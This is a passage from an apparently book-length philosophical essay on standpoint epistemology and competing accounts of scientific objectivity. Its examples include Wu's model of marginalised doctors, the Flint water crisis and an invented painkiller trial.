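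Nussbaum thinks women would have been unwise to attack the standard itself. She cites the legal scholar Michael McConnell, who argued that the usual standards of academic objectivity belong to a narrow liberal tradition, and that religious colleges may appoint people by standards that give weight to authority and faith. She concedes that she presents only part of a subtle argument. But a woman who tells a court that all standards are local will find it hard to object when a college dismisses her for criticising its church and says it was following its own standards.

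## Do people with less power see some things better?

A live-in housekeeper soon learns when her employer is in a bad mood, which of his friends bore him and how much he drinks. She pays attention because her job and her home depend on keeping him content. He may not know whether she has children. Anyone who wanted to understand how the household runs would do better to ask her than him, although he owns the house and probably had more schooling.

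Standpoint theorists, most of them feminist philosophers and sociologists, build on cases like this to argue that people with less power can come to understand some things about their society better than the people who run it. If they are right, critics of neutral objectivity can avoid the bias paradox, because they can prefer some partial views to others without calling any view neutral. But the housekeeper may know nothing about her employer's investments, and she may be wrong about why housekeepers earn so little. Standpoint theorists have to explain which things she is likely to see better, and why.

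### From Hegel's slave to the outsider within

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) traces the idea to the German philosopher Hegel, who thought we understand the relation between a master and a slave better if we start from the slave's life. The slave learns about the world by working on it, while the master only enjoys the things the slave makes. Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and later the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács made a similar claim about factory workers. An owner may see wages as just another price that two parties have freely agreed on. Workers who produce far more than they could buy with their wages have a reason to ask where the rest goes, so they were more likely to raise the question, whether or not Marx answered it correctly.

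In 1983 the American political theorist Nancy Hartsock extended the argument to women. She thought the work women do, much of it with children and in the home, gives them a more accurate view of human life than men have. People in ruling positions, in her view, have a "partial and perverse" understanding even when they mean well.

The Canadian sociologist Dorothy Smith explained how this could happen with an example that Harding summarises. Women do most of the work of looking after bodies, such as feeding children, washing the old and the sick, and cleaning the places where people live and work. This frees men in the ruling groups to spend their days on abstract ideas. The better the women do this work, the less the men notice it and the more they see it as something women do naturally. A sociologist who has never had to think about who washes his shirts may then write a book about "work"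 that covers only paid jobs.

Patricia Hill Collins, an American sociologist, wrote about Black women who worked as servants for white families. They overheard the families' conversations and saw their quarrels, but the families never treated them as members. Collins called someone in this position an "outsider within", and she saw Black women in sociology in much the same way. Wylie (2012) explains in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that Collins found sociologists' assumptions about families and the causes of poverty didn't match her own working-class Black upbringing. She knew the discipline well enough to use its methods, and her different background helped her notice what its members took for granted.

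### What standpoint theorists claim

Most standpoint theorists hold some version of three claims, which Tilton (2024) sets out in *That's Above My Paygrade*. The first is that what people know depends partly on their social position. The second is that people in marginalised positions, meaning those with little power in a society, have an advantage in understanding some matters. The third is that a standpoint is a critical understanding of society that people have to work for.

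Wylie discusses the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't find words for why she had left, and the officials turned her down. People did not yet use the phrase "sexual harassment". Wood and other women compared their experiences, found that what each had taken for her own bad luck had happened to nearly all of them, and named it "sexual harassment".

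Before that meeting, each woman had what Tilton calls a perspective, which comes with a social position whether or not a person thinks about it. The women reached a standpoint when they worked out the pattern. The housekeeper has a perspective on her employer, but to reach a standpoint on domestic work she would need to talk to other housekeepers and probably learn something about wages and the law.

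### Strong objectivity

Many anthropologists once explained human evolution by the demands of hunting, which they took to be men's work. According to Wylie, they wrote that a man in a foraging society who caught a small animal had hunted it, but that a woman who caught one had "gathered" it. A colleague who checked would have found no mistake, because he would have used the same words for the same events.

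Harding's main complaint about ordinary scientific method is that it misses assumptions all the researchers share. When different researchers repeat a study, one researcher's quirks show up as differences between the results, so the method is fairly good at removing them. A shared assumption, such as any common to all 73 teams who studied immigration, produces no difference, so nobody looks for it.

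Harding also thinks that scientists apply their rules too late. They have strict procedures for testing a hypothesis, but few for choosing a question or defining its terms, which is when shared assumptions usually enter. For example, an anthropologist who counts only men's catches as hunting has, before testing anything, ruled out the finding that women hunt.

Harding's remedy, which she calls "strong objectivity", is for researchers to examine themselves and their own community as critically as they examine the people or things they study. Because researchers have trouble noticing assumptions they all share, she argues that they should begin from questions that arise in marginalised people's lives. A sociologist who starts from a wife's day rather than her husband's job sees two workers in the family instead of one, and asks why women do most of the unpaid work and what would happen to employers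 if they stopped. Smith and Alison Griffith studied the school day in this way and found how much it depended on mothers who had time to make lunches, help with lessons and volunteer.

Harding says that the questions come from marginalised people's lives, but that researchers will often have to look elsewhere for the answers, for instance at what policymakers do. Starting from these lives doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. A researcher also doesn't have to be marginalised herself. Hegel wrote about the slave's perspective without being a slave, and Engels wrote about the working class although he helped to run a cotton business.

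The hunting example supports her view and also shows why the limits matter, because an excellent question first received a poor answer. Once ethnographers paid attention to what women did, they found that in some regions women's foraging provided up to 70% of the group's food. Women also travelled widely and often had a large say in where the group moved next. Some feminist anthropologists then proposed that "woman the gatherer" had driven human evolution. Within a decade, other feminists had criticised this as no less one-sided than the theory it replaced.

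Harding goes further than her examples support when she says that values which advance democracy have "systematically" produced less distorted beliefs than other values. She also rejects a friendly proposal that scientists keep neutrality as their aim and add her procedure to their methods, mainly because it suggests that ideas can escape their place in history. But people can measure what share of a group's food women bring in, no matter who first thought of measuring it. A scientist can therefore accept strong objectivity as a way of finding assumptions, much as Helen Longino's rules for criticism are meant to do, and still hope for results that favour nobody.

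Her procedure also tells people like the head teacher with the Christian calendar where to look for the assumptions they haven't noticed.

### A model of people nobody listens to

Harding chose her cases, so they can't show how often an advantage like this arises. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin*, Wu (2022) used a computer model to test whether being ignored by a more powerful group could, by itself, lead a group to know more. The paper is also the first chapter of her dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023).

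The model fits many situations, and doctors are a convenient example. Suppose 18 doctors have an old drug, which they know works for half their patients, and a new one, which works for 60%. The doctors know only that the new drug works for either 60% or 40%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives a patient whichever drug she thinks is better, then revises her confidence based on her own result and those her colleagues report.

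The revision follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. If a doctor's confidence is 0.7 and her patient recovers on the new drug, it becomes

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

If the patient doesn't recover, the doctor's confidence that the new drug is better falls to 0.61. It falls to 0.51 after a second failure and 0.41 after a third, so she goes back to the old drug. Three failures in a row happen about 6% of the time even when the new drug is better. Once she has gone back, she learns nothing more about the new drug from her own patients, because she already knew how well the old one works. If all the doctors give up on the new drug, none of them will find out they were wrong.

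Wu then divides the doctors into a dominant group and a marginalised one. Dominant doctors consider only each other's results, while marginalised doctors consider everyone's, because people with little power can't safely ignore those above them. The two groups are otherwise identical. Each run of the program ends when all the doctors are nearly certain that the new drug is better, when all have given up on it, or when the marginalised doctors are nearly certain and the dominant ones have given up. The reverse split can't last, because the marginalised doctors would keep learning from the dominant ones' results.

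She ran the program 10,000 times for each combination of settings, which covered groups of 3 to 18 and new drugs that ranged from barely better than the old one to much better. The marginalised doctors reached the truth more often and sooner than the dominant doctors. This result is close to being built into the rules, since the marginalised doctors see everything the dominant doctors see and more.

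More surprisingly, the marginalised doctors also did better than doctors in a community where everyone listened to everyone, although both had the same number of reports to go on. When everyone listens, reports of a run of bad luck with the new drug reach all the doctors at once, and they may all drop it. When the dominant doctors ignore some of those failures, a few of them keep using the new drug for longer. Reports of their later successes reach the marginalised doctors, who take it up again. The marginalised doctors' advantage held reliably unless the problem was so easy that the doctors settled it within about three rounds.

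The community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listened. The dominant doctors lost the most, because they ignored evidence that was freely available to them. Wu warns against concluding that we should ignore some people for their own good, because doing so would be unjust to them and would leave everyone else knowing less.

She also tried more realistic versions. When doctors mostly heard from their own group, so that the marginalised doctors received no more reports than the dominant ones, the marginalised doctors still reached the truth more often but generally took longer. When the dominant doctors discounted the marginalised doctors' results instead of ignoring them, both groups always ended with the same belief, and the marginalised doctors reached it first.

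The model shows that a group can gain in this way, but not that any real group has. It also explains less about oppression than it seems to. Wu's marginalised doctors have no special insight and no experience that the others lack. They treat as many patients as the dominant doctors and reason just as well, and they benefit only from their position in the flow of reports. Wu points out (Wu and Zollman, *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*) that industrial scientists who read academic research and keep their own results secret are in exactly the same position, although they are not oppressed.

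The marginalised group must also be able to learn what the dominant group knows. Kevin Zollman, who introduced this kind of model to the philosophy of science, notes that it doesn't apply where people are shut out of education. If the powerful kept their own results secret and used everyone else's, they would have the advantage.

### Trivial or false?

Some critics say that standpoint theorists face a dilemma. If they claim only that a wheelchair user knows more than most people about which buildings are hard to enter, they are right, but this needs no special theory, just as we need none to explain why a mechanic knows more than most people about cars. If they claim that oppressed people automatically understand society better than others, they are wrong, because some oppressed people believe the stereotypes that keep them down.

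Wylie replies that standpoint theorists don't have to suppose that all women share an essential nature, or that anyone knows better just by being who she is. Tilton adds that living with oppression differs from working on cars. People who have to play a demeaning role are more likely to notice that somebody is making them play it. A girl whom teachers scold for being loud, while they laugh at her noisy brother, has some evidence that quietness in girls isn't simply natural. Marginalised people also know that the stereotypes don't fit their own families and friends, which gives them a reason to doubt the stereotypes. And because the existing order disadvantages them, they have more to gain from finding out how it works. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) gives another reason, which is that they tend to know other people in the same position, who can tell them more.

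These are claims about causes, and they are not trivial, because each could be false in a particular case. For example, someone who can't leave a bad situation may find it easier to believe that it is fair, and so have a reason not to look closely. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, observes that feminist arguments for including more women and subordinated people in science usually depend on a causal claim of this sort, though often only implicitly.

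### Which women?

Critics also objected that Hartsock had written as though all women led the same life. She denied it, but the problem isn't limited to her work. A person can be a woman, white, rich and disabled, and so have more power in some ways and less in others. If less power brings more insight, it seems we should believe whatever the most oppressed person in the world says.

Harding answers that research should begin from many different lives, including lives that conflict with each other, rather than from any single woman's life, and that each helps explain some part of the social order. This works as long as the lives supply only questions, because questions can't contradict each other as answers can. But it doesn't help a researcher with funding for only one project decide which lives to start from.

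Two books from the 1970s, which Tilton discusses, show why the particular question matters. Susan Brownmiller, a white American feminist, argued in 1975 that rape was a means of keeping women under control rather than a series of random crimes. Her experience as a woman probably helped her to see this important point. But she also suggested that Black men were more likely than white men to rape, a myth that white people had long used to justify lynching. The Black philosopher Angela Davis criticised her for this. Brownmiller had learned nothing in her own life that alerted her to the mistake. Yet Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had already attacked the same myth in 1972, so being white made the mistake easier but not inevitable.

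### What oppression hides

Having little power can also keep people from knowing things. The philosopher Uma Narayan pointed out that oppression often consists partly in denying people an education. In 2023 Lidal Dror argued that oppressed people may also suffer from "false consciousness", the acceptance of ideas that serve their oppressors, and that their own experience may mislead them. He thought social scientists and historians who can do systematic research are best placed to understand oppression. He granted that oppressed people tend to know more about it than others do, but only because they have more of the relevant evidence and more reason to care, both of which other people could acquire.

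Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who has learned everything anyone could know about anti-Black racism in the United States without being Black. She doesn't know how it feels to experience that racism. But most claims about racism concern how people are treated, not how they feel, so Dror thinks she is at no general disadvantage in judging such claims.

The example of the shipyard that trained only men supports his view. Each woman who failed the welding test knew she hadn't taken the course and had good reason to suspect that this was why she failed. But she couldn't have known from her own experience that untrained men did no better, because someone had to count the results to find that out.

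Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, defend a stronger view against Dror. They say that some knowledge of oppression involves feeling, and that people who have never been oppressed in that way can't fully acquire it. Suppose a man who has learned from women's accounts that groping and catcalling are harassment hears a male colleague tell a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more often. He doesn't know whether this is harassment too. A woman who has heard such remarks for years may recognise at once what is going on, from a silence or a forced smile. However many examples he learns, he will meet new cases that they don't cover, and he can learn about those only by asking her. Walter and Mossner also quote the writer Julia Serano, a trans woman, who knew about sexism before her transition but says she "never fully appreciated what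 it meant to be sexualized".

This seems right about recognising particular incidents, and Dror's Jane may well miss insults that a Black colleague would catch. It is less convincing about the "workings" of oppression, such as how common harassment is, which employers tolerate it and what reduces it. Recognising incidents quickly doesn't settle those questions, just as a nurse who can spot a feverish child at a glance still needs records to trace an epidemic. The argument also doesn't show that the gap can never close. Women meet new cases too, and sometimes disagree about them, so their sense of what counts as harassment is also incomplete. Psychologists could measure how far a well-informed man's sense of it falls short of theirs, but Walter and Mossner rely on philosophical theories of emotion.

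### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò accepts that marginalised people know more about some things, but he thinks the usual way of acting on this, which is to listen to them and believe them, goes wrong. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist. She had dropped a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and she offered to give him her notes. But Táíwò is a professor whose Nigerian parents came to the United States as skilled workers. He had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen was thinking of, and neither had she.

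Táíwò argues that the advantages that separated his life from the lives of people most affected by injustice, such as his parents' qualifications and his advanced classes at school, also put him on the phone with a journalist. Those people are more likely to be in prison, out of work or without internet access, so they are rarely present when somebody asks for their view. Deferring to whichever member of a group is in the room may therefore give the group's most advantaged members control of its agenda, which Táíwò calls "elite capture".

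Táíwò prefers the example of Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents complained that it was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents gave their neighbours sampling kits and found scientists who could test the water. Together they showed that the report was false and the water contained lead.

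The residents had an advantage over the department at first, because they were drinking the water and had every reason to care. But lead has no colour or smell, so they could tell that something was wrong but needed a laboratory to identify it. Race alone would have been a poor guide to who knew best, because the emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the people it poisoned. Táíwò's proposal to build places where residents and scientists can work together is also a good example of Harding's method. The residents supplied the question and some of the evidence, and nobody had to defer to them about the chemistry.

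### An excuse for ignorance

Tilton worries about people who use standpoint theory to avoid learning anything. Some standpoint theorists say that only members of a marginalised group can reach that group's standpoint, and that people without it will miss something important, however hard they try. If both claims are true, men can never properly understand sexism, and white people can never properly understand racism. Tilton calls this the "strong epistemic disadvantage thesis".

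Her main example is *Down Girl*, a 2018 book on misogyny by the philosopher Kate Manne. Manne set out to explain how societies keep all women in their place, but concentrated on women like herself, who are white and heterosexual. She explained that her privileged position let her understand only a small part of the subject and that she would inevitably make a mess of the rest. Tilton points out that this apparent modesty relieves privileged people of blame for not knowing, since nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible. It also leaves all the work to the people with the least time and money for it.

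She rejects the claim that only the marginalised can reach a marginalised standpoint. Lerner reached one on the myth about Black men, and John Stuart Mill reached one on the position of women. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023) likewise separates the advantages of a social position, which not everyone can have, from the standpoint, which anyone can achieve. On this account, the housekeeper's employer could come to understand domestic work, but he would have to start from her experience rather than his own, read and listen a good deal, and accept some unwelcome conclusions about himself.

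Tilton doesn't think this is easy. The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour, mean well, and still misunderstand them while believing they understand them. Tilton answers that standpoints come in degrees, so a person can do more or less of the work of reaching one. She leaves open how anyone can tell who has done enough.

That gap matters more than she allows. Suppose a woman thinks hard about her life and concludes that her firm treats women fairly. A standpoint theorist could say that the woman hasn't yet achieved a feminist standpoint. But if the theorist says this about every woman who disagrees with her, she is using "standpoint" as a name for her own opinion, and no evidence could count against the claim that people with a feminist standpoint see more clearly.

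### Putting the claim to the test

The theorist can avoid this by deciding who has a standpoint based on what people have done, such as joining a group like Carmita Wood's, rather than on what they conclude. Then she can choose a question whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Tilton suggests that a woman in a philosophy department will probably judge better than her male colleagues whether it is sexist. To test this, researchers could ask every member of several departments to estimate how often men interrupt women in seminars and how much longer women wait for promotion, then compare the estimates with recordings and personnel files. If women's estimates were no more accurate than men's, the claim would be wrong about those departments. If women who had discussed their experiences with each other did better than women who had not, that would support the distinction between a perspective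 and a standpoint.

In this limited form, standpoint theory is quite likely to be true of some questions. The best candidates are questions about how powerful people treat those with less power, because people with less power have to pay attention to this and powerful people seldom do. People with less power still need a way to compare their experiences, and they also need records or laboratories to answer questions about rates or causes. There is much less reason to expect them to have an advantage on other questions. A poor patient is no better placed than her doctor to know whether a drug lowers a fever in a careful trial, but she may know why people on her street stop taking it after two days, which a doctor who has only read the trial might never think to ask.

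## What can objectivity mean without a view from nowhere?

A patient who knows why her neighbours stopped taking a drug may know something its testers missed. In an invented example, a company tests a new painkiller on 600 people with chronic back pain, giving half of them a placebo. After twelve weeks, it counts the people who have much less pain than before.

| | Started | Finished | Much less pain | Share of those who finished | Share of those who started |
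| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painkiller | 300 | 240 | 132 | 55% | 44% |
| Dummy pill | 300 | 285 | 114 | 40% | 38% |

The company leaves out everyone who quit and announces that its drug beats the dummy pill by 15 percentage points. A university statistician counts everyone who started and assumes that those who quit got no relief. By her count the drug leads by only six points, and even if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Many who quit say the drug made them too foggy to work, but the company's forms had no question about that.

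The company calls its result objective, but somebody decided what to ask and whom to count, so the word can't mean that nobody's perspective influenced the result. Philosophers who have given up on the view from nowhere have proposed other meanings, and each would require the company to do something quite different.

### Four conditions for a community

Helen Longino thinks objectivity belongs mainly to communities, not individuals. Evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, as with the fingerprints on the kitchen knife, and a scientist can't list all of her own. Other people can often spot them, especially people with different values. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, in *Values and Objectivity*, sets out the four conditions by which Longino judges how objective a community is:

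1. Venues for criticism. The journal that published the company's article should also publish the statistician's recount.
2. Uptake. Members have to change their beliefs over time in response to criticism. If the company thanks the statistician and goes on advertising 15 points, it fails this condition.
3. Shared standards. Critics need publicly recognised standards to appeal to. The statistician has one, because most people who run trials accept that they should count everyone who started.
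4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority. Wealth and social position shouldn't decide whose views people take seriously, though expertise can. A patient can't overrule the statistician's arithmetic, but the company can't ignore her report of fogginess because she cleans offices for a living.

The conditions require little of any one person. A company scientist may badly want a drug to succeed, as long as people who don't share her hopes can examine her work and she has to answer their criticisms. Unlike Harding's strong objectivity, the conditions don't require researchers to start from the lives of any particular group.

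Douglas points out in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* that shared standards and equality can conflict. People need some common ground to argue at all, but the more competence a community demands, the more alike its members become. If the company will discuss the trial only with people who can read a statistical table, it will exclude most of the patients.

It can also be hard to say who belongs to the community. Koskinen (2017), in *Where is the epistemic community?*, discusses researchers who try to match Indigenous peoples' oral traditions with floods and tsunamis, some of which happened thousands of years ago. Geologists and storytellers may share no journal or standards. We can't check whether a community meets Longino's conditions until we know who is in it.

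### Is the case for diversity political?

Longino calls the exclusion of women and some racial minorities from science "a cognitive failing" as well as an injustice, because a community that excludes them loses criticism that would help it avoid falsehoods.

The philosopher Karyn Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, supports Longino's conditions but denies that they bring this benefit. She argues that a theory that survives criticism from a diverse community has met that community's standards, but those standards may be bad. Communities have accepted theories that turned out to be false, and a diverse community could do the same.

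Longino answers that the world resists bad standards. "Hunger pangs are not banished on the say-so of tea leaves", she writes, so people who rely on tea leaves will eventually discover their mistake. Freedman replies that Longino assumes this without arguing for it. Longino also allows that several accounts of one thing can fit the world in different respects, as a road map and a relief map of the same hills do. Freedman asks what prevents two communities, each judging by its own standards, from accepting accounts that contradict each other.

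She concludes that the real reason for diversity is political, because scientists with varied backgrounds bring a wider range of human needs into research. To decide which kinds of diversity matter, such as whether a community needs a mix of races or of heights, we should therefore look at who benefits from the science and who bears its burdens.

Freedman is right that agreement guarantees nothing, but Longino doesn't need a guarantee to defend diversity. Freedman grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to notice an unwarranted assumption. If the company had included patients in planning the trial, one of them would probably have suggested a question about fogginess, and the answers would have made the results more accurate. Doubts about the world's resistance would apply to every trial, not only to Longino's account.

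Her political argument is also good, but it concerns a different question. Patients have to live with the fogginess, so they should have a say in how much is acceptable, even if including them doesn't make any figure more accurate.

### Results that survive a change of method

Another proposal, from Robert Nozick, concerns the result itself. He argued that a fact is objective if it stays the same when we move from one perspective to another, just as the distance from the church to the inn was the same on both surveyors' grids.

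Douglas thinks this isn't enough. Anyone can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit and back without losing anything, but the conversion works just as well for a broken thermometer's readings. To find out whether the thermometer is working, we should check it against something that measures temperature differently, such as an infrared scan. The two readings needn't match exactly.

The company's result does badly by this measure, because it shrinks from 15 points to six when the statistician makes a different but reasonable choice about whom to count. The company could look for independent evidence by giving patients step counters, since people in less pain probably walk more. If the counters showed a clear gain among everyone who started, the statistician should take the drug more seriously.

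Agreement between methods counts for much less if the methods share a flaw. If the company ran three more trials in three countries with the same forms, all of them would show no reports of fogginess, because the forms have no question about it.

Douglas also describes a more active test, using a finding to bring something else about. She takes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who noted that scientists don't doubt that electrons are real when they use them to make images of other things. A doctor could try something similar with a patient who agrees to it. If the fog lifts each time the patient stops the drug and comes back each time she restarts it, the doctor has good reason to blame the drug without first needing a community to agree.

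### Guarding against ourselves

In *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity*, Koskinen (2018) looks for what these uses of the word have in common. She says that when we call something objective, we rely on it and tell others that they can too. We do so because we believe that someone has averted important errors that come from human failings, such as wishful thinking, personal quirks and biases that a whole community shares.

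Not every error in research shows a lack of objectivity. If all the healthier patients in a trial landed in one group by chance, the trial would give a wrong answer, but nobody would say that the researchers lacked objectivity. *Objectivity in contexts* (Koskinen, 2020) describes a researcher who overlooks relevant data out of ignorance and adds them as soon as somebody tells her. Koskinen uses this case against philosophers who treat objectivity as a collection of good qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. She argues that, on their view, "objective" risks meaning no more than "good".

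On Koskinen's account, a company testing a drug should list the ways people might go wrong and find a precaution for each. Nurses may score patients generously if they know those patients have the real drug, so nobody should tell the nurses who has it. Analysts may pick the method of counting that gives the best result, so they should publish their method before they see the data.

These precautions work against individual failings, but they don't help if every pain specialist thinks fogginess is a trivial complaint. Koskinen describes one strategy that anthropologists and historians of science use against shared biases. They withhold judgement on whether the beliefs they study are true, so that they don't explain other people's beliefs as custom and their own as the result of evidence. An anthropologist could study a village's remedies this way, but the company can't, because it has to find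 out whether its drug works. Koskinen thinks researchers can use the strategy only when they are at some distance from the people and ideas they study.

A risk of error doesn't show that an error has occurred. Harding (2015) remarks in *After Mr. Nowhere* that drugs don't fail to work just because their makers hoped to get rich. The company's profits are a reason to check its trial more carefully, but they aren't evidence of whether the drug works.

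Koskinen says that her account explains what people mean by "objective", but doesn't tell them which risks are important. So the company could still guard thoroughly against careless nurses, never consider its specialists' indifference, and sincerely call the result objective. But the patients can now ask which errors the company guarded against and point out the one it missed, which is more useful than replying "you're biased too".

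### Seeing what others can't

All these accounts treat individual observers' peculiarities mainly as something to correct for. Quill Kukla, an American philosopher, thinks some of these peculiarities are a source of knowledge.

Philosophers generally assume that whatever justifies one person in believing a claim can justify anyone else who encounters the same evidence and reasons properly. Kukla rejects this in *Objectivity and Perspective in Empirical Knowledge* (2006). In Kukla's view, people may have traits they could easily have lacked, such as a particular upbringing, that give them objective knowledge others can't get by the same route. Toribio (2024) opens an article with Kukla's line "Careful attention will not reveal colors to the color-blind". Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real", which roughly means answering to how things are, and that may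 be easier for some people to see than for others.

The physician whose touch Marey distrusted may have been in this position, since she could feel something real in the pulse that a novice couldn't. In the painkiller trial, a woman who has cared for a husband on similar drugs may notice at once that a patient is foggy, while the patient's doctor sees only a quiet, polite man.

Alice Crary, another American philosopher, extends the idea to moral features of the world. In the interview *Wittgenstein and Feminism*, Crary and Provost (2022) discuss her distinction between two conceptions of objectivity. On the narrower one, we come to see the world as it is by becoming as dispassionate and neutral as we can. On the wider one, which she defends, we also need virtues such as experienced judgement and the flexibility to take up other perspectives.

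Crary's main example in *The methodological is political* is sexual harassment. She thinks people recognise it as abuse only if they appreciate how bias makes women vulnerable. Someone who doesn't would see only a series of remarks. She therefore disagrees with philosophers who accept value-laden methods only as temporary tools for making neutral debate possible, and with those who conclude that because nobody is neutral, nobody can be objective. In her view, both groups wrongly assume that being objective means being neutral.

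Crary praises Crenshaw's writing on sexual violence against Black women in the United States, which teaches readers to see how several facts fit together. Sexual assault was part of Black women's working lives for centuries. Courts took a woman's chastity as a sign of her honesty, while racist myths portrayed Black women as promiscuous, so juries were less likely to believe them. Men who assaulted them also tended to get lighter sentences. Crary's case is weaker for individual facts such as the length of a sentence, which anyone can check whatever their sensibility. It is stronger for what the facts amount to together, since a reader could know each of them and still miss the humiliation of testifying in such a court.

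This view could be used to justify dogmatism. If some things are visible only to people with the right sensibility, anyone, even a fortune-teller, can dismiss a critic by saying that she lacks that sensibility.

Kukla replies that inquiry should still aim for reasons accessible to everyone, though a person can know something before she has made her reasons accessible. So someone who sees what others miss should try to help them see it. Crary rejects neutrality as an ideal of this kind, but she doesn't have to disagree with Kukla, because people can want everyone to share their reasons without wanting the reasons to be neutral. She also counts flexibility of perspective as a virtue, so a person who never considers how things look to her opponents falls short by Crary's standard.

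People who lack the sensibility can often test those who claim it. A colour-blind man can number some red and green cards on the back, shuffle them, and see whether his friend sorts them the same way every time. The statistician could show experienced carers videos of 20 patients, with a coin toss deciding whether each was on the drug. If the carers identified 15 or more correctly, they would have done something that guessing achieves only about one time in fifty. Doctors who saw no difference in the videos would then have good evidence that there was one.

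This test wouldn't show that the fogginess outweighs the pain relief, or that a remark is harassment. On such questions, the person making the claim can only offer comparisons and reasons, and listen to people with similar experience who disagree with her.

### Should authors say who they are?

Some researchers respond to the critique of neutrality by including a positionality statement, a passage that describes their social position and how it may have influenced their work. A 2018 article on the hashtags #BlackGirlsRock and #WhiteGirlsRock, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief*, includes the sentence "I acknowledge my standpoint as an educated Black American woman". The researcher adds that she has observed Black online spaces without taking much part in them.

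Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues that these statements matter for surveys and experiments as much as for interviews, because researchers always choose samples and categories, and these choices are never socially neutral. On this view, readers who know the researchers' position can better understand how they reached their conclusions and how other assumptions might have led to different ones. Supporters also see the statements as part of research ethics.

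In *Positionality and Its Problems*, Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should avoid positionality statements, for three reasons. Authors can't write credible ones, because their position also limits what they can say about it. The statements are unnecessary, because science reduces bias through an honest collective process, not through its members' biographies. And asking for personal details weakens the norms that keep research impartial.

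The company's chief scientist might write that he is a healthy man who has worked in the drug industry for twenty years. He wouldn't mention forgetting to ask about fogginess, because he wouldn't know he had forgotten. This supports the first reason, but his statement is still useful because it tells us to ask people in a different position what he may have missed.

The second reason is close to Longino's view, and it is the best of the three when the collective process works. But if everyone in the process has the same background, somebody has to notice. Statements are one way to find out, and a journal could also survey its authors.

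The third depends partly on how readers react. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer ran two studies with 621 people on how the public responds to learning that a researcher has a personal stake in a topic. People who already sympathised with the topic trusted such a researcher more, while people who disliked it trusted the researcher less. The studies didn't test full positionality statements, but if readers treat those the same way, the statements will mostly strengthen opinions readers already held.

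Some critics of positionality statements share their aims. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, argue that scholars who confess their privilege may reinforce the hierarchies they mean to expose. According to an essay in Inside Higher Ed, few research reports include a statement, and the burden of writing them falls on a small number of scholars. If those scholars mostly belong to groups that readers already notice, the dominant group's perspective still passes as neutral.

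Authors can often do more good by declaring their choices than their identities. If the chief scientist writes "we left out the 75 people who quit", the statistician can put them back in, but knowing that he is a healthy man doesn't let her make a similar correction.

### One virtue or several?

Douglas's 2004 list suggests that philosophers needn't choose only one of these accounts. She distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and groups them by where we should look to see whether they apply.

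| Where to look | Sense | What it would take in the painkiller trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dealings with the world | Manipulable | Doctors can reliably bring on the fog by starting the drug and lift it by stopping |
| | Convergent | Pain scores and step counters both show an improvement |
| One person's thinking | Detached | The analyst doesn't leave out patients because they spoil the result |
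| | Value-free | The analyst lets no moral or political values into her reasoning |
| | Value-neutral | A reviewer takes a balanced position between people who most want relief and people who most want a clear head |
| A group's way of working | Procedural | Any clerk who adds up the forms gets the same total |
| | Concordant | Carers who haven't conferred pick out the same patients as foggy |
| | Interactive | The company, the statistician and the patients argue through their disagreement |

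Douglas argues that none of these senses reduces to another. For example, an analyst who does not favor any result can still trust a faulty instrument. Clerks can all add up the forms the same way even if the forms leave out the fog. One person working alone can collect convergent evidence. Douglas would drop the value-free sense, because she thinks scientists need values to weigh errors. She also does not think value-neutrality is always good, since nobody should look for a balanced position between racists and their opponents.

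She leaves out knowledge that is independent of all human knowers, because we have no way to tell whether we have it. She says we could perhaps tell if we met non-human knowers and compared our findings with theirs. Williams hoped for something similar from his alien investigators, but a drug regulator can't make that comparison.

Most of the accounts on this list are compatible. Longino describes objectivity as a virtue of communities and Nozick describes it as a virtue of results, so the company could have one kind without the other and should want both. Koskinen's account explains why we use the word "objectivity" for all of them.

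But the more a trial relies on fixed procedures, the less it can use Kukla's and Crary's skilled observers, because a form that any clerk can score misses what only an experienced carer can see. The company can ease this conflict by having carers rate the patients without knowing who is on the drug, but it still has to decide what to conclude when the carers' ratings differ from the forms' scores.

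Because "objectivity" has so many senses, some philosophers would rather give up the word. Hacking called "objective" an "elevator word", which lifts a discussion above the matter in hand without adding to it, just as "it is true that the cat is on the mat" adds nothing to "the cat is on the mat". Matthew Brown thinks the word means either freedom from values, which is a harmful ideal, or a jumble of unrelated virtues. Harding, however, argues that it is too powerful to discard.

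The trial partly supports Hacking. A statistician learns more from "the nurses didn't know who had the drug" than from "the trial was objective", and she can check the first claim. But most people who buy the painkiller will never read the trial, and they need to know whether somebody looked for the mistakes the drug's makers were likely to make. The company can use "objective" to tell them that somebody did, as long as it can also say which mistakes it looked for.

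## Whom do neutral rules and procedures protect?

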